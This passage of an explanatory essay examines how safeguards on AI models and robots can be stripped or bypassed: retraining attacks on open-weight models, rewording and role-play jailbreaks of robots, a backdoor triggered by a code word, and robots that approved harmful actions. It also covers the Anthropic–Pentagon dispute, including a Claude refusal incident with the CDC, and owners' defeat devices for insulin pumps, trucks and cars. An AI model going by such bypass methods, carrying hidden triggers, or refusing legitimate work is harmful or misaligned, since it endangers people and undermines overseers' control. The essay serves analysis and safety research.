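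The choice of L_TR made a large difference. Tamirisa and colleagues had more success using it to raise the model's entropy on forbidden text than using it to maximise the attacker's training error. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its guesses about the next word, so a model with high entropy is close to guessing at random. With this approach, entropy eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack. When they maximised the attacker's error instead, the model blocked only the first few steps, and the simulated attacker soon recovered.

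They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, using up to 26 kinds of retraining, most of which ran for 500 steps. They measured the results with multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons, where guessing scores 25%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, so lower is safer.

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before retraining | TAR after retraining | Best of four other methods after retraining |
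|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 |

These results are impressive, but accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. TAR also did much less to preserve refusals than to suppress knowledge. After retraining, attempts to trick the model into harmful answers succeeded about 62 to 64% of the time (the paper gives both figures), compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The refusal test is more relevant to robots, since most of their limits concern actions rather than knowledge.

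### What later tests found

Qi, Wei and colleagues soon repeated the tests of TAR and another defence with small changes, such as a different random starting point or different training software, and the original conclusions no longer held. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) cites their work, among other evidence, in arguing for harsher tests of such defences.

In *TamperBench*, the broadest comparison so far, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each combination. They kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its general ability. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a fully useful answer to a harmful request, every model scored above 0.74. Five of the models had special defences, including one that TAR's developers had published. TAR lowered the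 worst score by 0.12, but even before tampering, that model scored only about 18% on a general knowledge test, against about 45% for the undefended version, partly because it gave answers in the wrong format. In a smaller trial, larger models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were no safer.

Hossain and colleagues also found that harmless retraining made models more willing to answer harmful requests. If the daughter retrained an unlocked robot's model to understand her father's dialect, she might weaken its refusals without intending to. She probably wouldn't notice, because the robot would seem to work better. A manufacturer that lets owners retrain a model should give them a test of its behaviour limits to run afterwards.

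The newest results, from May 2026, concern an attacker who keeps training the model for longer. Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defences into two strategies. The first tries to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. The second lets it learn but is meant to ruin its general abilities in the process, so that the attacker is left with a useless model. This second strategy could be dangerous in a robot, which might lose its competence while holding a person.

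They tested six of the defences, though not TAR, on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They ran each combination at three training speeds, making 72 runs of 3,375 steps each. In every run, the model ended more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale. The defences made almost no difference on Llama-3.1 at the fastest training speed, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528.

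One defence did hold on one model, Zephyr, whose score never rose above 0.069. But the defended Zephyr started out much less capable, scoring 0.425 on general questions against 0.664 without the defence. Zloczower and colleagues can't tell whether it would have withstood a longer attack. Each run used only one random starting point, although 72 results in the same direction are unlikely to be luck.

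In their papers, developers often report that such defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best lasted several hundred in other researchers' tests, according to a 2025 review cited by Hossain and colleagues. The 2026 runs fit the lower figure reasonably well, since harmfulness rose within the first 1,125 steps in most of them.

### Leaving the knowledge out

All these defences try to restrain a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Retraining can often restore this knowledge quickly, because safety training tends to hide it without erasing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried removing the material from the training data so that the model would not learn it in the first place.

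O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Before training, a program searched the documents for listed terms related to biological weapons. The strict filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the documents for the main phase of training. A milder version used a small AI model to readmit harmless documents in the final phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

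The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the forbidden material, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't bring back the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the other safeguards.

Retraining for ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 chips. At that pace, a safeguard that lasts for 500 steps would delay someone who has the equipment and the examples by less than an hour. With filtering, the examples may become the main obstacle, since they have to teach the model the subject. The test material that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost its developers over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

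A filtered model can still use a dangerous passage that someone includes in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues added a second safeguard after training, which reduced this problem, but none of their models withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. Their models were also weaker than other open models of the same size. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions on one subject.

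Filtering the training data also seems to keep facts out of a model, but not tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model can be rude or obliging without precise knowledge, whereas a recipe depends on facts that appear in only a few documents.

Filtering is therefore of little use for the care robot, because the knowledge it needs to hand the father one pill at eight o'clock is also enough to hand him ten.

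### When robots refuse

Rewording an order can get past the limits trained into a robot's model, without any retraining. In 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues tested three systems controlled by language models, including a Unitree robot dog, and often had a 100% success rate in getting them to accept harmful orders. In *Science Robotics* in April 2026, Robey and others argued that the guardrails on such robots block plainly harmful orders but fail when someone frames the same action differently. They also argued for safety layers outside the model, much as Barez did.

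A request can be framed as a story, a poem or a role-play, according to Kikar's *חוקרים מזהירים*, a report from an Israeli news site. A chatbot that goes along with a story usually just produces more text, but a robot turns the model's answer into movement. Kikar also describes a study by King's College London, the University of Birmingham and Carnegie Mellon University in which every model failed at least once. Models approved actions that included taking crutches or a wheelchair away from a disabled person.

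That example also shows how far a layer outside the model can help. A robot's separate stop circuits and force limits work however someone words the order, so they would keep the care robot from crushing the father's hand. But no force limit would stop the robot from carrying his walking frame into the next room slowly and gently, without touching him. The manufacturer could add rules about the walking frame, and perhaps about his glasses and telephone, but it won't think of everything. A trained limit is worth having for cases nobody foresaw, as long as nobody relies on it to prevent injuries that a simpler device could prevent.

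Recent models that control a robot may not reliably refuse even plain orders to do something hazardous. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a test in which Robocurve put three models in charge of real pairs of robot arms. Two of them, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were among the most capable models available. In 300 trials of five hazardous tasks, the models explicitly refused only 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task every time. The robots didn't necessarily do what they were told in the remaining trials, since they may have misunderstood the order or dropped a knife.

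In one test, Robocurve placed a doll resembling a baby next to a baguette and told a robot to stab whatever wasn't the bread. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, a Romanian report based on one in Metro, says that robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of tests, and in 88% when the researchers deliberately made the camera images unclear. A household robot's camera can get greasy in normal use, so poor vision deserves as much testing as clever wording. According to Știrile ProTV, Google claims that its new robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, can recognise dangers, refuse dangerous instructions and ask a person for help.

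A model can also pass ordinary tests and still contain a hidden fault. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* that computer scientists planted a backdoor in an AI model and could trigger it with a single code word. An owner who downloads a stranger's modified model is unlikely to find such a word by chance. A signature on the model would help her if it came from someone she had reason to trust.

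### The robot that changed sides

Ten years earlier, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), two roboticists at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, asked how easily someone could turn a well-behaved robot into a harmful one. Their experiment in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* used two small humanoid Nao robots, one standing in for a human and the other acting as its assistant. Reaching one of two buttons on the floor brought a reward, and reaching the other brought a penalty. Only the assistant knew which was which.

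About once a second, the assistant's program considered five actions. The assistant could do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to one of them. For each action, the program predicted where both robots would end up and gave each of them a score,

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the robot's final distance from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 on the wrong button and close to 1 well away from it. The program then chose the action with the highest total value, Q. In the original version Q was simply the human's score, q_human. When the "human" headed for the wrong button, the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the right one. Otherwise it didn't interfere.

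Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the one line that calculated Q. With Q = q_robot, the assistant ignored the "human" and walked to the rewarded button itself. With Q = −q_human, it pointed to the wrong button whenever the "human" was heading for the right one, and did nothing when the "human" was already making a mistake.

The change was so small because the program needs the same information to harm someone in this game as to help her. In both cases, it has to predict where the "human" is going and how pointing will affect her, and identify which outcome is bad for her. Only the use of the prediction changed, and in the last case the change amounted to a minus sign.

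The "human" in the experiment was a machine that always followed the assistant's pointing, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot could fool real people so easily. Today's AI models also have no single line that contains their values. But a better understanding of a person still makes it easier for these models to help or harm that person. A care robot that knows the father is unsteady on his left leg can use this to support him or to make him fall.

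Vanderelst and Winfield considered requiring a robot to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and disabling it if the check failed. They thought this feasible but unlikely to deter determined designers or hackers. Such a robot would also have the same weaknesses as other robots that need a server's permission. They concluded that engineering alone couldn't prevent misuse and that governments would have to regulate the people who build robots.

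The conclusion surely holds for designers, because whoever builds a robot can leave out the check, but it is less convincing for owners. A line of code that is easy to find and change is also easy to put in a small signed file, where most owners couldn't alter it and an independent examiner could read it. A manufacturer can't separately sign a tendency spread across billions of parameters. It can only sign the whole model, which also prevents the owner from making harmless changes.

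### A licence with a remote restriction

Some developers of open-weight models try to keep control through the licence. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption (2024)* describes a family of licences called OpenRAIL, which forbid certain uses of a model, such as harassment. People may otherwise use, change and share the model freely, but they must pass on the same restrictions, including with any retrained version they publish.

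The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence. In one clause, the licensor reserves the right to update the model electronically and to restrict, remotely or by other means, uses that violate the licence. The same clause requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version.

The clause resembles a remote disable but provides no way to carry one out. A downloaded model is a file of numbers, which can't receive a command. The developer could distribute the model with a program that checks for permission, but the user could run the model with a different one. The International AI Safety Report, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, likewise states that nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

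The clause is more useful where the developer still has a connection to the model. If customers use the model through the developer's website, the developer can block an account, and the clause makes it harder for the customer to claim breach of contract. (The dispute over Anthropic's usage limits for Claude is partly about how much control a developer keeps over a model in a customer's own systems.) If the care robot's manufacturer had built it on an OpenRAIL model, the model's developer couldn't reach the robot, because only the manufacturer could send it updates. The developer would have to ask the manufacturer to act, or sue it.

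A lawsuit is a real threat to an established company that violates a model's licence. The developer can also ask websites to take down copies that violate it. But the developer first has to discover the violation, and a model running on someone's own computer doesn't send the developer a record of how it is used. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence (2025)*, a study of 1.7 million online model repositories, found that only about 650,000 had a licence, and it calls for better ways to check whether people comply. It also lists well-known model families whose licences don't restrict behaviour, including Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen, so a person who dislikes one model's terms can often download another.

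## The court dispute over Anthropic's control of Claude in military systems

A developer whose model runs on someone else's computers may have a contract with the customer but no technical means of enforcing it. In 2026 two American courts examined how much control one such developer, Anthropic, keeps over its AI model Claude. The customer was the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, and it claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later gave up most of that claim but still won one of the two cases.

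### Two uses that Anthropic excluded

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could select and fire on a target by itself.

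These exclusions were purely contractual, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the largely undisputed facts. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov included a program that scored the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the program couldn't affect the model's behaviour.

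In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth thought that a supplier that set its own limits was trying to get a veto over military decisions.

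The Pentagon had some reason to worry about a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to the two exclusions, but only if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask for them. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander would not want to have to call a company for permission during an attack.

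Then an Anthropic executive, in a comment to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. The conservative site RedState notes in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) that media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The record in Lin's case doesn't show what worried the executive, or that Anthropic did anything to stop the use. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to it.

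### The designation of March 2026

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what is needed for national defence. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

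Hegseth issued the formal designations in early March under two statutes. They barred Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, although contractors could still use it elsewhere. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about their latest draft contract.

Lin found it hard to reconcile this email, and the threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, with a real fear of sabotage. Her doubt is reasonable, though a customer can badly want a product and still fear depending on its supplier. The threat is harder to explain, because it would force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the military.

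### Could Anthropic disable or alter Claude?

Michael set out the government's reasons for the designation under the statute in Lin's case in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of hidden biases and backdoors, and of "drift", meaning that the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

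Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the model is in place on the Pentagon's systems. The model is a fixed set of parameters and doesn't change by itself. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it completely. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before it is approved for operational use, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests.

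This evidence came from Anthropic itself, and Yarbo had also assured a customer that he had exclusive control of his mower. But the Pentagon could check such an assurance much better than a mower's owner could, and it had good reason to contradict Anthropic. It didn't, and nothing in its own record described how a backdoor would work. In August, Lin wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government also abandoned the claim in the Washington case.

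Claude Gov therefore had no remote disable like those manufacturers build into vacuum cleaners and mowers. On commercial Claude, by contrast, Anthropic runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Whether a developer can interrupt a model depends on where the model runs and who can reach it, so buyers can't tell from the brand alone.

### Two statutes and two rulings

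Anthropic challenged one designation before Lin in California and the other before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that second designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict.

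The statutes define a supply-chain risk in similar but not identical words.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do to the product | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
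| The effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" its function | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its function |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin held that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk under § 3252. She interpreted the statute in light of its history, which concerned attacks by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing before acting. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

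In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, started from Anthropic's open admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted this training as manipulating Claude's design and operation. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so a bad motive wasn't necessary. RedState quotes Katsas as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions", and as calling the manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk.

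The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its views on regulation. The courts may have differed on this partly because of what each reviewed. Lin reviewed the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which went far beyond military procurement.

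Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress passed the act to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and hadn't meant it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

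The majority's reading fits the statute's wording fairly well. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, and someone can extract data without meaning harm. But the reading is extremely broad. Training shapes how a model behaves, so every developer "arranges" or "controls" every model it sells. The main protection left for suppliers is that the agency head must find that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority accepted Hegseth's findings on both points, although declining to buy Claude might seem an obvious alternative. The government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor", as Lawfare wrote about the California case.

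On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to narrower threats. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance.

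Lin's ruling doesn't help contractors who work for the Pentagon, because the designation under § 4713 applies independently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the designation as binding unless a court or the government changes it.

### Refusals on record and refusals to come

The D.C. Circuit relied partly on occasions when Claude had refused tasks for government users. Lin's order describes one from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this, and nothing in the record suggested that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution.

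The incident proves that trained limits can unintentionally obstruct legitimate government work, but not that Claude Gov would refuse a military order or that Anthropic would use training to win a contract dispute. The majority still worried about the last possibility. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

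Anthropic trains Claude, so it is certainly able to build the two disputed exclusions into a later model. The evidence that it is willing to do so is weaker. It does train some limits into Claude, such as a refusal to help make biological weapons, but in Claude Gov the two exclusions were in the contract and Anthropic had no way to enforce them. The two courts differed on how much evidence the government needed to predict that the company would move them into the model.

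The fear makes more sense for the next version of Claude than for the one already running. If the Pentagon had kept Claude Gov, Anthropic couldn't have changed that copy, but AI models become outdated quickly and the Pentagon would soon have wanted a better version, which only Anthropic could train. If the new model refused some surveillance tasks, the Pentagon would have had to accept the refusals, keep the old model or change supplier. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the D.C. Circuit considered Anthropic's influence over Claude enough to count as a risk because Anthropic trained the model and could theoretically issue updates.

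A disabling command can stop a machine while someone is relying on it. A limit in the next version has no effect until the customer installs that version, so the customer can test it first and reject it. Such a limit is a much weaker form of control, provided the old version keeps working and the tests can detect the limit.

However, tests can't rule out every refusal. A model that refuses 0.3% of realistic requests would have about a one in twenty chance of refusing none of 1,000 such requests in a Pentagon test (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Over 100,000 requests in service, it would refuse about 300. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, and testers could easily miss a refusal that occurs only in an unusual kind of battle. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Rao called the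 model "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was "still unpredictable".

That is the government's best argument, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic being dishonest. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic disables particular tasks and also trains Claude on broad principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom. Nobody can list in advance everything that a model might treat as a breach of such principles. A soldier whose targeting system stops responding is in the same danger whether the cause is sabotage or a conscientious developer's choices. The government can also fairly argue that elected officials and the law, not a company's judgement, should decide what the army does.

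Anthropic's best reply is that its competitors' models are black boxes too. According to Lin, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model, and its remaining complaint was that it didn't trust the company. But Anthropic had told the Pentagon about the limits, let others test each version, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A developer also knows things about its model's failures that a customer may not. If it believes the model can't reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, for example, selling it to fire weapons unsupervised would be irresponsible. Punishing a supplier for stating such limits could lead others to keep quiet about theirs, which would leave the military less well informed.

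Both arguments are strong, but they support different measures. The government's argument is a good reason to keep Claude out of systems that must never refuse, or to stop buying it. It is a weaker reason to forbid contractors from using Claude in any of their work for the Pentagon, since much of that work surely involves no weapons and an occasional refusal would be acceptable.

### What this means for a private owner

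Neither ruling gives the buyer of a robot or an AI agent a right to have the product's limits removed. The D.C. Circuit interpreted a procurement statute that protects government information systems, and didn't order Anthropic to change Claude. Lin didn't order the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms. Under both decisions, Anthropic could still sell a model with limits, and the Pentagon could refuse to buy it.

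The daughter who bought the care robot couldn't use § 4713 against its manufacturer, even though a weight limit "controls" the robot as the majority uses the word. She also has less bargaining power than the Pentagon. She can't negotiate the terms, she has no laboratory to test a new version, and the manufacturer may install it overnight without asking. If she stops buying, her father still needs someone to lift him out of bed.

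She does face the same problem as the Pentagon when a new version arrives. Even if an examiner proved that the robot's manufacturer had no way to switch it off, an update could still make it refuse something it did the day before. The Pentagon could at least have kept the old model while it tested the new one, and an owner who cannot do that has more reason to worry about updates.

The ruling may affect private buyers indirectly, through companies that also sell to governments. Suppose one of the robot makers that pledged not to weaponise their robots built that limit into software it sold to a US agency. If the software counted as information technology under the act, the agency could cite the D.C. Circuit's reading against the company. The company might then drop the limit for every customer, or make a separate government version, as Anthropic did.

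## What owners' modifications have done, and who is liable for them

Owners have been changing the limits on their machines for years, and in some cases researchers or regulators have measured the results. Harishankar's vacuum is only one anecdote, and nobody appears to have counted how many household robots owners have modified or how many people those robots have hurt. There are longer records of modifications to insulin pumps, diesel trucks, driver-assistance systems and drones.

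### Insulin pumps that run patients' own software

A mistake in the software that sets insulin doses could kill a patient with type 1 diabetes. People with the disease make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and have to get it from injections or a pump. Too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and too much can cause severe hypoglycaemia, in which blood sugar falls so low that the person needs someone else's help and may have a seizure.

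Patients and their families began writing such software before manufacturers sold pumps that adjusted the dose automatically. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) describes one of these programs, Loop, which dates from 2015 and runs on an iPhone. Loop predicts the patient's blood sugar from sensor readings, the insulin already given and the carbohydrates the patient has entered. It then raises or lowers the amount of background insulin the pump delivers.

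At first Loop worked only with certain Medtronic pumps, which patients could control largely because Medtronic had failed to secure them against remote commands from anyone. A stranger could in principle have used the same weakness to change someone's dose, so Medtronic recalled a group of older pumps in June 2019. By then, volunteers had also made Loop work with a newer pump, the Omnipod, after testing it among themselves for months.

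The best evidence on patient-built software comes from CREATE, a randomised trial in New Zealand reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). Researchers assigned 44 patients to a modified version of AndroidAPS, another program from the patient community, and 53 to a pump and glucose sensor without it. About half of the 97 were children aged 7 to 15. Over 24 weeks, the share of time that the AndroidAPS group spent in the target blood sugar range rose from 61.2% to 71.2%, while the other group's share fell from 57.7% to 54.5%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or 3 hours 21 minutes a day. Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis.

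The benefit is convincing, but the trial was too small to establish how safe the software is. Forty-four people using it for 24 weeks is only about 20 years of use. If severe hypoglycaemia occurred 15 times in every 100 years of use, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of no cases in a group this size. The researchers also chose the software and the pump, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when patients set up a system alone. One of the researchers, Dana Lewis, had helped create the dosing algorithm.

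The Loop study is closer to ordinary use. Lum and colleagues followed 558 new users aged 1 to 71 for six months without giving them guidance on how to use the program. Time in the target range rose from 67% to 73%, and the improvement began on the first day. Users had 51 confirmed episodes of severe hypoglycaemia, or 18.7 per 100 years of use, compared with a rate of 181 per 100 years that they had reported for the three months before the study. Five of the 51 episodes involved a seizure or loss of consciousness. The researchers attributed one of the 51 to Loop.

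That tenfold drop probably overstates Loop's benefit. Participants reported the earlier episodes from memory and nobody checked them, whereas the researchers reviewed every later one against a strict definition. Some people may also have turned to Loop after an unusually bad few months, and the study had no comparison group to show whether they would have improved anyway. It left out 241 of the 799 people who enrolled, nearly all because they had supplied too little data. That group would include anyone who gave up after a bad first week. The rate of 18.7 is also higher than in studies of commercial systems, though some of those studies excluded people who had recently had a severe episode.

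Loop's users weren't typical patients either. Of those who gave the information, 86% had a university degree (or, for children, a parent with one), and 70% lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year. Their blood sugar was already well controlled on average. Lum and colleagues found similar benefits among poorer participants, but only 33 had household incomes below $50,000.

Neither study compared patients' software with a manufacturer's automatic system, but a few smaller ones did. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* lists a British study in which 30 people with do-it-yourself systems spent 78.5% of their time in the target range, against 68.2% for 38 people with a Medtronic system. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*, discuss a four-week randomised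 trial of AndroidAPS with 20 adults, which had results similar to those of commercial systems and raised no safety concerns.

The newest comparison, *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026), covers 198 young people in British Columbia. It found no significant difference in time in range between 143 users of open-source systems and 55 users of a commercial one. One person in each group had a severe hypoglycaemic episode. The paper calls the open-source systems "non-inferior", which is rather strong, because only 30 people in one group and 33 in the other still supplied time-in-range data after 18 months. A diabetes clinic had also built and supported the open-source systems, so these patients had more help than most Loop users.

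In May 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients against using unauthorised diabetes devices after one user needed treatment for an insulin overdose. ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023) noted that the open-source systems lacked FDA approval, so clinicians had to be willing to learn about them and support their patients. In January 2023 the FDA cleared a version of Loop from Tidepool, a non-profit whose staff had worked on the Loop study. According to Hejla and colleagues, the main American and European diabetes associations now recommend supporting patients who choose open-source systems.

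### Diesel trucks without emission controls

Modern diesel trucks carry equipment that traps soot and breaks down nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Some owners remove it to get more power or avoid expensive repairs. The US environmental regulator, EPA (2020), estimated that people had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in a decade, or roughly 15% of such trucks in the country. Over their lifetimes, these trucks will emit more than 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides, about a ton each, and 5,000 extra tons of particles. Green Car Reports quotes the agency's comparison with adding more than nine million unmodified trucks to the roads, which works out to about 16 for each modified truck.

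The estimate is based on about five years of investigations, and EPA cautioned that it did not measure how common tampering was. Investigators presumably missed some sellers, so the true number may be higher. But EPA traces the pollution to "known sales" of devices that defeat emission controls, and some buyers may never have installed them. Even if a fifth of buyers didn't, the harm would still be very large.

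Most of these owners needed little skill, because many companies and individuals sold ready-made hardware and software for the purpose. The sellers were skilled, the trucks ran well, and the modification was a success for the customer.

Locking owners out wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because an engine maker allegedly weakened emission controls too. When Cummins agreed to a settlement, EPA announced complaints alleging that more than 630,000 Ram pickups with Cummins engines had illegal defeat software, which weakened their emission controls while letting them pass the standard tests. That is more trucks than the agency had found with the controls removed, though each one probably polluted less. An owner who couldn't inspect the software had no way to discover this.

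The US Clean Air Act lets a mechanic temporarily disable an emission control when a repair requires it, provided the control works properly afterwards. In guidance on farm machinery in February 2026, the EPA confirmed that this applies to farmers fixing their own equipment. Some manufacturers had cited the Act as a reason not to share repair software. Treating temporary and permanent disabling differently is sensible, because turning a control off for an afternoon does far less harm than removing it for the life of the tractor.

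### Inattentive drivers and unblocked drones

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. The car checks for hands on the wheel and warns the driver if it detects none. Autoblog (2018) reported that a company was selling the Autopilot Buddy, a $199 accessory that defeated this check. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, told the company to stop. In the agency's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018), its deputy administrator called a product intended to circumvent driver attentiveness "unacceptable". Such accessories count as vehicle equipment, so the regulator could act against the seller without having to find the buyers.

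Nobody appears to have published how many people bought these devices or how many of them crashed. NHTSA later focused on the car's own design. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update to strengthen the warnings and checks. The following April, NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate, partly because owners had to opt in to some of it and drivers could easily reverse it. The agency had also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot seemed to have played a part, but that figure covers inattentive drivers in general and can't be used to estimate the harm from defeat devices.

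On 13 January 2025, DJI itself replaced the no-fly blocks on its drones in the United States with warnings, which use the FAA's maps, according to DJI (2025). Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* quotes the company as "placing control back in the hands of the drone operators", who are legally responsible for the flight. DJI also pointed out that the authorities could now identify offenders through Remote ID. Pilots still need official permission to fly in restricted airspace, but once they have it, they no longer need DJI to unlock the drone.

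A drone collided with a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles on 9 January 2025, four days before DJI stopped blocking flights in no-fly zones. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) cited the collision as a reason to doubt the change, but it is, if anything, evidence that the old system didn't prevent every dangerous flight.

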